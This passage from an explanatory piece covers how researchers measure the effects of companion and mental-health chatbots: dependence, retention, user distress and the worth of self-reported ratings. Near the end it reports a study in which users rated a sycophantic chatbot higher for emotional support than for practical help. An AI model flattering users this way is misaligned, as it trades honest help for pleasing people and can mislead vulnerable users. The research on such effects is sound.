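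To detect dependence, researchers can observe what people do when they are free to stop. At the end of their study, Kirk and colleagues let participants choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial in which people either chatted with Replika, a companion chatbot, or played word games for three weeks. Four weeks after the trial ended, the researchers checked how many in each group had carried on. They needed the word-game group for comparison because people also continue with many harmless habits. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues gave 981 people separate questionnaires on emotional dependence and problematic use during a four-week trial. These are also self-reports, but they cover warning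 signs and don't count frequent use as a success.

### What only users can report

Experience ratings are still worth collecting, partly because a chatbot can't help people who stop using it. Suppose one chatbot lowers depression scores by 4 points in people who keep using it, but only 30% do because it is awkward to use. Its average benefit is 1.2 points, while a chatbot half as effective that keeps 80% of its users averages 1.6. If the first chatbot fails in a trial, its designers can see from a low usability score that they may need to fix the menus rather than the therapy.

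A chatbot that leaves someone feeling humiliated has also harmed them, even if their symptoms are the same a month later. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, about 16% of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. But a useful conversation can also be unpleasant, such as when someone faces a fear or admits a fault. Researchers therefore need to ask what upset the person and whether they later thought the discomfort was worthwhile.

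The user is the final authority on how a conversation felt. A clinician may consider a reply warm and appropriate when the user felt patronised by it. Users also know things that no transcript contains, such as whether they tried the advice and how their family reacted.

Users can be discerning when the question is specific. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues found the warmer versions more likeable but not more helpful. In one of the studies by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people rated a sycophantic chatbot well above a neutral one for emotional support (d = 0.54) and for making them feel good about themselves (d = 0.73), but almost the same for practical advice and new perspectives (d = 0.07). A single question about overall satisfaction would not have shown that difference.
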